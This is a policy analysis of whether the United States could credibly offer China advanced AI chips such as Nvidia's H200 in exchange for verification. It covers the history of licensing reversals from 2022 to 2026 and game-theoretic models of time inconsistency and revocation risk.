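# Revocable export licences and the credibility of offering AI chips in return for verification

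## What is offered: AI chips in return for verification

An access-for-verification offer is a promise to sell advanced AI chips to a state if it accepts checks on where the chips are or what they do. The supplier is the state that controls the sale (here mostly the United States), and the buyer is the state whose firms want the chips (here mostly China). If such a deal worked, the buyer would get computing power that its own industry can't yet match, and the supplier would learn things about the buyer's data centres that it could otherwise only estimate or learn by spying. But the supplier sells under licences it can withdraw, so before agreeing, the buyer has to consider how long its access will last.

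### Chips and licences

An AI accelerator is a processor that does many simple calculations at the same time, which is most of the work in training an AI model and running it afterwards. Developers link thousands of them together in data centres. The American company Nvidia designs the accelerators most in demand, and recent dealings with China have centred on its H200. The H200 isn't Nvidia's newest chip, but Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, put it about 32% ahead of the best Chinese chip, Huawei's 910C, in processing power and 50% ahead in memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data.

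A country's "compute" is its total computing power. More compute lets a country train larger models, serve more users and run more research. Feith (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, called it the factor likely to decide the AI contest between the US and China. Some Chinese executives have described a shortage of it. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that money had never been his firm's problem, but the chip bans were.

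How large the gap is depends on who counts. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the American lead somewhere between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, gives the United States 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China 15%, which is only 5 to 1. The two measures differ, but part of the trouble is that outsiders don't know how many chips China has: estimates of Huawei's output for 2025 alone ran from 200,000 to about 800,000. (A deal that included a count of chips would settle some of this.)

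An export licence is a government's permission for a particular sale abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and decides on applications, and it can refuse a licence, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. The conditions for Nvidia's H200 chip are heavy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) lists a cap on total shipments to China at half of equivalent American shipments, a requirement to document downstream users, and limits on resale and on remote access by outsiders. Jensen Huang, who negotiated for Nvidia, told Congress that the US government also takes 25% of the proceeds, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*.

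### What verification could cover

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) divides verification into checking whether the chips stay in authorised places, whether their buyers and renters are legitimate, and whether the computing serves a prohibited purpose. An international agreement would probably also need a count of the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry for this, in which owners tell a central regulator which chips they hold and where, and the entry is updated after every sale.

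On-chip verification means functions in or around a chip that let an outsider confirm its location or use. In the simplest method, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, this can locate a chip to within about 50 miles and needs only a software update. That is precise enough to tell Shenzhen from Singapore, but it doesn't show what the chip is computing. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, suggests verifying use through metering, in which the chip keeps a record of its activity that could expose a violation without exposing the data.

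An inspection sends people instead. BIS already runs end-use checks, in which it verifies that the user, the use and the destination match the rules. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes how far such checks might have gone under a rule that BIS drafted and then withdrew: American officials inside foreign data centres, looking over the servers and reading the operating logs. Inspectors can see far more than a timing signal reveals, but only on the day they come. On-chip functions run all the time and show less. They also require the buyer to trust something the supplier's industry made, and a buyer will suspect any such function of being able to switch the chip off. (The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks, includes language against reading it as a demand for a kill switch. A later law could drop that language.)

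Location is easier to verify than end use. Avellar and Grunewald look for ways to verify location that BIS and exporters could put in place in about a year, whereas the Institute for Security and Technology calls checking end use inside China "structurally very difficult" because firms can redirect chips after import, shell companies can hide who benefits, and Chinese policy deliberately mixes civilian and military industry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues more generally that export controls rely on an ability to check use after the sale but do not provide it. The supplier most wants to know how the chips are used and can't find out without the buyer's help, which is the case for offering chips in return.

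### The order of the exchange

The current licence conditions and the published proposals suggest a sequence like this one:

| Stage | Who gives | What they give | Can they take it back? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terms | Supplier | A public promise and the first licences | Yes, quickly and cheaply |
| Disclosure | Buyer | Lists of chips, sites, owners, customers and uses | No |
| Access | Buyer | Verification software on the chips, entry for inspectors | For the future only; the supplier keeps what it has seen |
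| Investment | Buyer | Data centres and software designed around the supplier's chips, orders that domestic chipmakers lose | Hardly at all |
| Delivery | Supplier | Chips, in batches | Undelivered batches yes, delivered chips no |
| Upkeep | Both | More chips and technical support from the supplier, continued checks from the buyer | Yes, on both sides |

The supplier gives up almost nothing by granting a licence, because it has not yet shipped any chips. The buyer has to make substantial concessions from the start. According to Fudan University's reading of leaked drafts of the withdrawn BIS rule, anyone who wanted more than 1,000 top-end chips would probably have needed American approval before applying for a licence, and would have had to disclose the data centre's purpose, its tenants and the architecture of the models.

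The buyer's side of the deal also tends to last longer. Once the supplier knows where a rival's data centres are and who uses them, cancelling the deal doesn't return that knowledge. A domestic chipmaker that has lost several years of orders may never catch up. The American deals in the Gulf in 2025 show the mismatch in length between friendlier states. The United Arab Emirates accepted security conditions that included removing Huawei equipment, and it promised about $1.4 trillion of investment in American energy and AI projects over ten years. In the same period the United States authorised chips equivalent to at most 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell model for two companies, in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. (A pledge spread over ten years is easy to slow down, which gives the Emirates some leverage of their own.)

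The supplier also takes a risk, because a delivered chip works for years. Phillips-Robins and Tan note that DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the controls tightened in 2023. A buyer that received its whole order at the start could shut out the inspectors the next day, and the supplier would then have given too much too early. Delivery in batches guards against this but leaves the buyer exposed until the last batch arrives. Information also goes out of date, so a list of data centres from 2026 will be a poor guide to 2030.

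Economists and political scientists have terms for parts of this problem. A credible commitment is a promise that others can expect its maker to keep because breaking it would be impossible or would leave the maker worse off. Time inconsistency means that a promise worth making today may not be worth keeping once the other side has acted on it. Hold-up is when one side reopens a deal after the other has made investments it cannot recover, for example when a supplier demands a larger share of revenue once the data centres are built. Issue linkage is making cooperation on one issue depend on cooperation on another.

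### Who has proposed it

The "Secure Chips Agreement" proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes closest to a pure exchange of chips for verification. Its members would agree not to use the most advanced chips for excessively risky training runs, and non-members would have restricted access to those chips, so access is the benefit of joining. The proposal would build up to this agreement in stages, from giving each chip a unique identity to verifying chips' locations.

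The rebuilding.tech proposal is more modest, and the United States could adopt it alone. BIS would allow extra exports, perhaps up to an earlier limit of 1,700 chips, if the chips carried a new "High Security" certificate for functions such as location checks and metering. The proposal aims partly to detect chips moved to a restricted region, so it suits sales to third countries better than sales to China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise recommended using chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states", while doing more against smuggling to China.

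Other papers propose verification between the two powers without offering chips in return. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts an agreement for a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs and use chip tracking as a way to check compliance. Each side would offer restraint. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* comes closer to the licensing problem. It considers a shared control list under which chip exports to listed countries would need a licence from an international authority, but concedes that this looks hard to protect against a country that later decides to break the arrangement.

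Phillips-Robins and Tan, by contrast, propose a plan for selling to China that doesn't depend on the buyer's conduct. Washington would sell chips no better than those China makes in volume, and cap the quantity so that the American lead stays around 8 or 9 to 1. They also report a stricter version from Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, in which sales stop whenever the lead falls below 10 to 1 and may resume when it recovers. A limit based on the ratio is simpler to run than verification inside China, though the ratio is hard to estimate. It is also a poor fit with an offer of access in return for verification, because a buyer could honour every term and still lose access to chips if Huawei's chip production improved.

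Fudan University's analysis gives a Chinese view of trading chip access for monitoring. It describes the withdrawn BIS rule as "largely one-way transparency" and says that inspections of foreign data centres would challenge the host country's judicial sovereignty and data security. Its examples are European and Southeast Asian, but the objection would surely be stronger in Beijing. The analysis also raises the suspicion that Washington could keep competitors as long-term followers by controlling the volume and performance of the chips it exports. A buyer that believes this will see even a generous offer as a way to delay the buyer's own chip industry.

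Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that access to AI chips will keep its value as an offer, because smuggling is reportedly widespread, developers such as DeepSeek get more out of less hardware, and the advantage is shifting towards whoever spreads AI through an economy fastest. It also calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial", and favours several layers of control shared with allies, including controls on cloud access. The efficiency argument is weaker than it looks, because a developer with better algorithms can still do more with more chips, and Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit Chinese firms' computing resources. Chinese companies also still want the chips, and had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by April 2026. But their government can stop them from importing the chips, and in September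 Chinese customs was still blocking H200s that Washington had licensed, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. An offer therefore has to be worth something to the Chinese government, which may care more about dependence on American chips than about this year's supply.

### Where the governments stand

No government has formally offered a rival chips in return for verification, as far as public reporting shows. The H200 licences tie access to checks, but the United States set those conditions itself, and they bind companies, not the Chinese state. When American officials offered China relief from chip controls in June 2025, the White House adviser Kevin Hassett said they wanted rare earths and other critical minerals in return, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Offers to Lift Some Chip Controls* (2025).

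Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and mostly kept AI safety and chips apart. Stan reports that they discussed shared safety standards in Beijing in May but signed nothing, and that the US trade representative said afterwards that chip controls had not come up. As the September summit in Washington opened, Trump said he expected no steps on guardrails and wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

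The September summit produced a safety channel. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create a line of communication for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese statements, which match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side has made clear which incidents would justify using the line or what each would have to tell the other. Governments choose what to report through such a channel, whereas verification is for cases where the other side doesn't want to take the report on trust. The passages on AI in the two statements mention neither verification nor chips.

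In Shenzhen on 19 November the presidents went slightly further, at least in words. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they hadn't gone into what "minimum" meant. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials had said beforehand that Trump wouldn't raise Nvidia with Xi. Three days before the meeting, the United States had announced further limits on Chinese access to advanced American chips.

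## The supplier's record: chip sales to China banned, allowed and stopped again

The limits Washington announced before the Shenzhen meeting came after four years of changing rules. The United States had banned sales of its best chips to China, let Nvidia sell weaker ones, banned those too, and then allowed stronger ones in return for a share of the proceeds. A Chinese official judging an offer of chips in return for verification would probably look at this record first, because it is the best evidence of how long an American permission lasts.

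### Controls and redesigned chips, 2022 to 2024

Until 2022 most Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best data-centre chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended this with a rule it released on 7 October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes that rule as putting controls on advanced computing chips. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. It required a licence for any chip that passed thresholds for both computing speed and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Applications for China faced a presumption of denial, so BIS would refuse them unless it found a strong reason not to.

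The rule applied only to chips that met both thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the links between chips and leaving the processors almost unchanged. It sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek was still able to train its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

BIS closed the gap in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test. The new rule was to take effect on 17 November 2023, a date also given in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. But on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement applied to its chips immediately.

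Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, with about 15% of the H100's computing speed but more memory, which helps in running a trained model. In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo publicly warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip to get around the limit, she would control the new one the next day. The government did not restrict the H20 until sixteen months later. But the warning still matters for judging later promises, because Raimondo had told companies that keeping within the published limit would not protect them.

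### The H20 in 2025

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and on 14 April that this would last indefinitely. Nvidia told investors that the stated reason was a risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. (NPR had reported on 9 April that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the H20 after Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club. The government's letter arrived the same day.)

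Nvidia had built the H20 for China and had little use for it elsewhere. It warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments, and later recorded $4.5 billion. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier in that quarter and couldn't deliver another $2.5 billion worth. Nvidia, the American seller, bore most of the direct loss from this reversal, while Chinese customers lost chips they had planned to use.

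The ban lasted three months. On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that it would get licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the next day that the sales were part of a deal with China over rare-earth magnets. This fits what Hassett had said in June about wanting minerals in return. Huang had also met Trump a few days before the announcement.

The licences arrived only in August, after Nvidia had agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. Trump confirmed the deal on 11 August and said he had first asked for 20%. Later that month, Nvidia reported that the government had still not published a regulation setting out the payment. Demanding a share of revenue comes close to hold-up, because Washington reopened the terms four weeks after giving its assurance, although it made the demand of an American company. The licences also produced very little trade.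 Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, by which time Beijing was discouraging purchases.

### The H200 in 2026

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%. The H200 has more than six times the H20's computing speed. Trump had met Xi that autumn. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a report that Trump approved the sales after intense lobbying by Huang.

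The rule that carried out the decision, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), appeared on 15 January 2026, 38 days later. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and its equivalents, but buyers still have no right to a licence. The rule also requires a check on every shipment before export. The government collects its 25% as a tariff when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, pass through the United States on their way to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the chips take this route.

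BIS approved the export of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, out of 3.4 million that companies had applied to send, according to licensing records that a House committee released in November (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026). Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's 75,000. Both companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, and the department added some approved buyers to that list only after BIS had cleared their licences. A buyer's legal standing in Washington can evidently change between approval and delivery because of a decision by a department that doesn't issue the licence.

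The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026, and US records mark them "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that there had been only "minimal exports" of H200s (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

Sales then picked up. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If each chip sold for roughly $30,000 (Nvidia doesn't publish its prices), that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. Around 600,000 more H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. Nvidia had probably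 not yet booked most of these as sales, since they far outnumber the chips its revenue implies.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. The American approval still stood, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The chair of Nvidia's board spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace", which could refer to Beijing's import limits, the political mood in Washington or both.

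This stop differs from those of 2023 and April 2025 because the government withdrew nothing. Anyone designing an offer of chips still has to plan for such a stop, because the chips belong to a private company, and an export licence allows it to sell them but doesn't oblige it to. To promise delivery, the government would need a signed commitment from Nvidia or would have to buy the chips itself.

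### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting computing power in data centres abroad. BIS restricted this in November 2026 with a rule that requires a licence for advanced chips, anywhere in the world, if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic, or about 760 H200s. Exporters also now need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is American.

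Accounts of the timing differ. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), had the rule take effect immediately on 16 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster works from the text of the rule, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives these dates:

| Step | Date or period |
| --- | --- |
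| BIS files the rule for public inspection | 16 November 2026 |
| Publication and entry into force | 19 November 2026 |
| Conditional grace period for qualifying shipments already on their way | 30 days |
| Data centres already serving such companies above the threshold must obtain a licence | Within 90 days of entry into force, so by 17 February 2027 |
| Public comments close | 19 January 2027 |

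Accounts differ on who gets the 90 days. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, says they are for companies with pending or continuing chip sales. The provision that Morrison Foerster cites applies to data centres that were already providing the service before publication. A shipper with chips at sea has only the 30-day clause.

The rule's reach matters more to a buyer than its dates. The controls of 2022, 2023 and April 2025 mainly stopped future deliveries, and chips already in China kept working. The new control also covers later changes of use. If someone who holds the chips starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold, the rule can apply even if that person took no part in the original export. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS makes "contestable" claims about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese companies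 before the rule. An operator that believed its earlier arrangement was lawful may find that the US government disagrees. Johnson notes that BIS issued the rule without prior notice and comment, under its authority in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

Commercial recommender systems, which shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, can qualify for an exemption from the rule. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. That scheme took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme, then left it formally in place for eighteen months. In the meantime, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb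 China's access to AI chips* (2026), restricted Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

### Departments at odds

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the November rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which directed the agency to issue it. Agencies don't usually disclaim their own regulations in press releases.

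The dispute behind this was over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips and is suspected of diverting some to China. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, but the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not done so. The Commerce and Justice Departments replied that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and that Justice had since taken the lead. Trump attributed the dispute to some people wanting to be friendly with China and others wanting a "blowup", and called both attitudes acceptable.

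Commerce staff seem to have been under pressure to approve exports. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter, who said that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 licences. Two of them, according to Stanciuc, said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. The sources are anonymous and Kessler's department was under attack that week, so their accounts deserve some caution. But they are consistent with the licensing records, which show that Commerce approved large orders for companies that the Defense Department lists as military.

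If they are right, the H200 policy depended on one official's readiness to overrule his colleagues, and a buyer would need to know how long he was likely to stay in office. Even if the departments agreed, a buyer might not be able to rely much on the policy. On 20 November, one day after the new rule took effect, Trump said that the United States was "not allowing data centers to go into other countries" and promised tremendous penalties. He added that he hadn't briefed his officials, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

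### How long each policy lasted, and why it ended

Each policy's length here runs from the day the government announced or imposed it to the day it was replaced, except that the H20's return is counted from Nvidia's announcement.

| Policy | From | To | Length | Main reasons for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A800 and H800 sold without a licence | 7 Oct 2022 | 23 Oct 2023 | 381 days | Security: BIS closed a gap in its thresholds |
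| H20 sold without a licence | 17 Nov 2023 | 9 Apr 2025 | 509 days | Security: risk of use in a supercomputer |
| H20 sales stopped | 9 Apr 2025 | 14 July 2025 | 96 days | Trade bargaining over magnets, company lobbying |
| H20 licences promised, no payment announced | 14 July 2025 | 11 Aug 2025 | 28 days | Trump's demand for a share of revenue |
| H20 licences for 15% | 11 Aug 2025 | 8 Dec 2025 | 119 days | Company lobbying: the H200 offer overtook it |
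| H200 licences for 25% | 8 Dec 2025 | In force when Nvidia stopped shipping on 17 Nov 2026 | 344 days to that date | No withdrawal by the government; Nvidia gave no reason |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 13 Jan 2025 | May 2025 | 4 months | Protests from industry and allies |
| AI Diffusion Rule unenforced, nothing in its place | May 2025 | 19 Nov 2026 | 18 months | Security (diversion), domestic politics |

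None of the permissions for direct sales lasted seventeen months. A buyer who started planning a data centre around one could easily have seen it change before the building was finished.

The government gave a security reason each time it tightened the rules, and those reasons had a basis in fact. Chinese companies did train strong models on H800s, and they did get around the ban on imports by renting chips abroad. But Washington had held these concerns for years, so they rarely explain the timing, which domestic politics seems to have decided. Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and officials could see throughout 2025 that Chinese companies were renting chips in South-East Asia. The rule came within days of Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive, which followed scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*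 (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to that scandal.

The United States loosened its controls for commercial and diplomatic reasons. The clearest diplomatic case is a separate control on companies owned by firms that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has blacklisted. BIS imposed it on 29 September 2025 and suspended it 42 days later, on 10 November, after Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce. Unlike the H20 and H200 decisions, this suspension had a stated length. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) set it to run until 9 November 2026. A concession with an end date is less generous than an open-ended one, but the buyer can at least plan around the date.

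### Whether any reversal answered a breach

An offer of access in return for verification assumes that the buyer can keep its access by meeting the agreed terms. In the published record from 2022 to 2026, no rule change followed a finding that a licensed Chinese buyer had broken the conditions of its licence.

In 2023 there were no licence conditions to break. Nvidia had met the published thresholds, but BIS decided it had set them in the wrong place. The H20 also needed no licence until April 2025, and the government's stated reason for then requiring one was what might happen to the chips. It published no evidence against any particular customer. The later price changes had nothing to do with conduct.

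The November 2026 rule comes closest. The government cited an "unacceptable risk of diversion" in the five added countries, and it had a real suspect in Megaspeed, a Singaporean intermediary under investigation. But the rule applies to every data centre above the threshold that serves Chinese companies, including those whose operators nobody has accused of anything. Many of the customers were using a route that was open to them on a common reading of the law, as Representative Michael Lawler had told Congress when he introduced a bill to close it. A state that had signed a verification deal could fairly ask whether all its companies would lose access because of a scandal at one company.

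A more charitable explanation is that the United States applied its rules to all Chinese buyers because it had no means of telling which ones complied. Verification might allow it to cut off one offender without restricting the rest. The record can't show whether it would do so, because the government has never had that kind of verification in China.

### What so small a sample can show

Revocation risk is the chance in a given year that the supplier withdraws access even though the buyer has kept its side of the deal. In the 4.1 years from 7 October 2022 to 19 November 2026, the US government twice withdrew permission for chips that Nvidia was lawfully selling to China, first the A800 and H800 in 2023 and then the H20 in 2025. If withdrawals come at random and at a steady rate, *n* of them in *T* years put the chance of at least one in any year at 1 − e^(−*n*/*T*). This gives a rough estimate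 of about 39% for two withdrawals in 4.1 years, or about 52% if the restriction on overseas data centres counts as a third.

The estimate is very uncertain because there are so few events. With two events, the usual 95% interval for the annual probability runs from about 6% to about 83%, and with three it runs from 14% to 88%. A risk near the bottom of these ranges would be fairly ordinary for a business, but near the top no sensible buyer would build anything that depended on the chips. Even so, the data make it hard to defend an assumption of 1% or 2%.

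The method also makes assumptions that are probably false. The events weren't independent, since each rule responded to how companies had adapted to the one before, and they came from two administrations with different aims. The rate also depends on the starting date, and counting from 2012 would lower it by including a long period of open trade. Counting withdrawals also leaves out how long they last. A buyer with some chips in stock could have waited out the 96 days without the H20 if it had known in April that the ban would end in July.

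A more serious problem with the 39% figure is that none of these buyers had accepted data-centre inspections in exchange for chips, so the United States lost no information by cutting them off. The figure is therefore closer to the background rate at which the United States changes its chip rules when no deal restrains it. A verification deal might lower that rate, because cutting off a buyer would then mean losing information from inspections. It might also raise it, because inspections can turn up things that anger people in Washington.

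### The case that the core has been steady

Some observers see a consistent policy in the same record. Morrison Foerster's lawyers concede that it hasn't been linear, but they see a clear long-term trend of BIS progressively expanding its controls since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". On this view, the reversals concern older or weaker chips, while the refusal to sell China the best ones has survived a change of president and a good deal of lobbying. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, notes that Blackwell, the generation after the H200's, stayed barred from direct export even as Washington approved the H200.

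When BIS loosened the rules for the H200 in January 2026, it kept the presumption of denial for reexports and for Chinese-owned companies abroad. In May it reminded exporters that they still needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), that requirement dates from November 2023 and stayed in force when the administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. Someone who read only these provisions would have predicted much of what BIS did next.

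This reading is right about the most advanced chips, and it rules out the idea that American chip policy is simply random. But the core of the policy is steadier relative to Nvidia's catalogue than in absolute terms. The H100 was among the chips that BIS barred from sale to China in October 2022. The H200 matches its computing speed and has more memory, yet by December 2025 Washington was willing to sell it to China because Nvidia had moved on to Blackwell. The limit rises as the best chips improve, but nobody has published how far behind them a chip must be to qualify for export to China.

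The United States has refused for four years to sell China its best chips, but that consistency does little to show a buyer that it would be a reliable supplier. An access-for-verification offer would probably cover chips like the H20 and H200, for which the policy keeps changing. If it covered the best chips instead, Washington would have to give up the one position it has held throughout, and the buyer would have no record from which to judge how long the new one would last.

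## Testing whether the supplier has reason to keep its promise

The United States has never had a deal to supply chips in return for verification, so its record offers only limited evidence of how it would treat one. A buyer can also ask what the supplier would gain by breaking its promise once the buyer has done its part. The buyer can ask this without judging whether American officials are honest, because a government that signs in good faith may still find two years later that it would do better to stop the chips.

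### Why a sincere promise can fail

The idea of time inconsistency comes mainly from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott 1977), which showed that a government that always chooses the best policy for its current situation can end up worse off than one that follows a rule. One of the paper's examples is a flood plain. The government would rather nobody built there, and if people believed it would never build dams, they would stay away. But they know the government will protect any houses that are built, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but a government that always did so would get fewer inventions.

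In their two-period version, people make choices x₁ and x₂, the government sets policies π₁ and π₂, and S measures how well things turn out. People choose x₁ with an eye to the policy they expect later, so x₁ depends on π₂. When the second period arrives, the government takes x₁ as given and picks π₂ so that

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

The best plan, seen from the start, adds one more term to the left-hand side before setting it to zero:

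∂x₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁)

This term is the effect of expected policy on what people do beforehand. By the second period they have already acted, so the government no longer has a reason to count that effect.

In a chip deal, x₁ is the buyer's decision to disclose its data centres and install verification, and π₂ is the supplier's decision whether to keep selling. The buyer discloses because it expects to receive more chips, but once the supplier has the list of data centres, it no longer needs to sell chips to get it.

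In Kydland and Prescott's account, a government is tempted to break its promises even when it thinks about the whole future and wants what is best for its people, because nothing makes later policymakers consider how people's expectations of them shaped earlier decisions. A supplier and a buyer who are rivals share fewer interests than that government and its people, so the supplier's temptation should be stronger. But a single large buyer can punish the supplier by sending the inspectors home, whereas the many homeowners in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example can't punish the government.

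### When keeping the deal pays

Suppose the deal gives the supplier a benefit *b* each year, made up of what it learns from verification, its share of the chip sales and any restraint the buyer accepts. Revoking the licence gives the supplier a one-off gain *g*, because the buyer runs short of chips at a bad moment and may make concessions to get them back (the hold-up problem), while the supplier keeps what it has learned. The buyer responds by ending all cooperation for good.

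The discount factor *d* is the weight the supplier gives today to a benefit that comes a year from now. At *d* = 0.9, next year's dollar counts as 90 cents. If the supplier keeps the deal, it can look forward to *d·b* from next year, *d²·b* from the year after and so on, which adds up to *d·b*/(1 − *d*). This year's benefit doesn't matter because the supplier gets it either way. The promise enforces itself if

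*d·b*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *g*

For an illustration, let *b* be $5 billion a year and *g* $20 billion.

| Discount factor | Future benefits, $ billion | After subtracting the gain from revoking, $ billion | Does the promise hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 45 | +25 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 20 | 0 | Only just |
| 0.7 | 11.7 | −8.3 | No |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | −12.5 | No |

The break-even point is *d* = *g*/(*g* + *b*), which is 0.8 here. Small changes in *d* near the top of the table have large effects. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 removes more than half the value of the future.

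These figures are invented, but $5 billion a year isn't absurd. The US government's 25% share of Nvidia's licensed sales would come to about $2.4 billion a year at the pace of the quarter to October 2026, and the rest of *b* would have to come from verification and restraint. The gain from revoking is much harder to put a dollar figure on, and a national security official might refuse to try. It may be easier to ask how many years of benefits the gain is worth (four, in the example).

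The condition also relies on the buyer never coming back. If the buyer returned after missing two years, the supplier would lose only $4.5 billion plus $4.05 billion, or $8.55 billion, at *d* = 0.9, and revoking would easily be profitable. The buyer would have to stay away for six years to make revoking unprofitable. Chinese companies were eager to buy again after the H20 ban of 2025, so if the decision were theirs, the supplier would have little reason to fear a long boycott. Beijing's import limits have shown that it can hold them back, but six years without the best available chips would be a lot to ask of its own AI industry.

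The yearly benefit may also shrink, because the supplier learns much more from the first full list of data centres than from the fifth update. A buyer that discloses everything at the start therefore has less to withhold later.

### Elections and the discount factor

The discount factor *d* depends on both the officials' patience and the deal's chance of surviving. Suppose officials value a certain dollar next year at 95 cents today, and the deal has a chance *s* of surviving each year regardless of what they do. Then *d* = 0.95·*s*, which reaches 0.8 only if *s* is at least about 84%.

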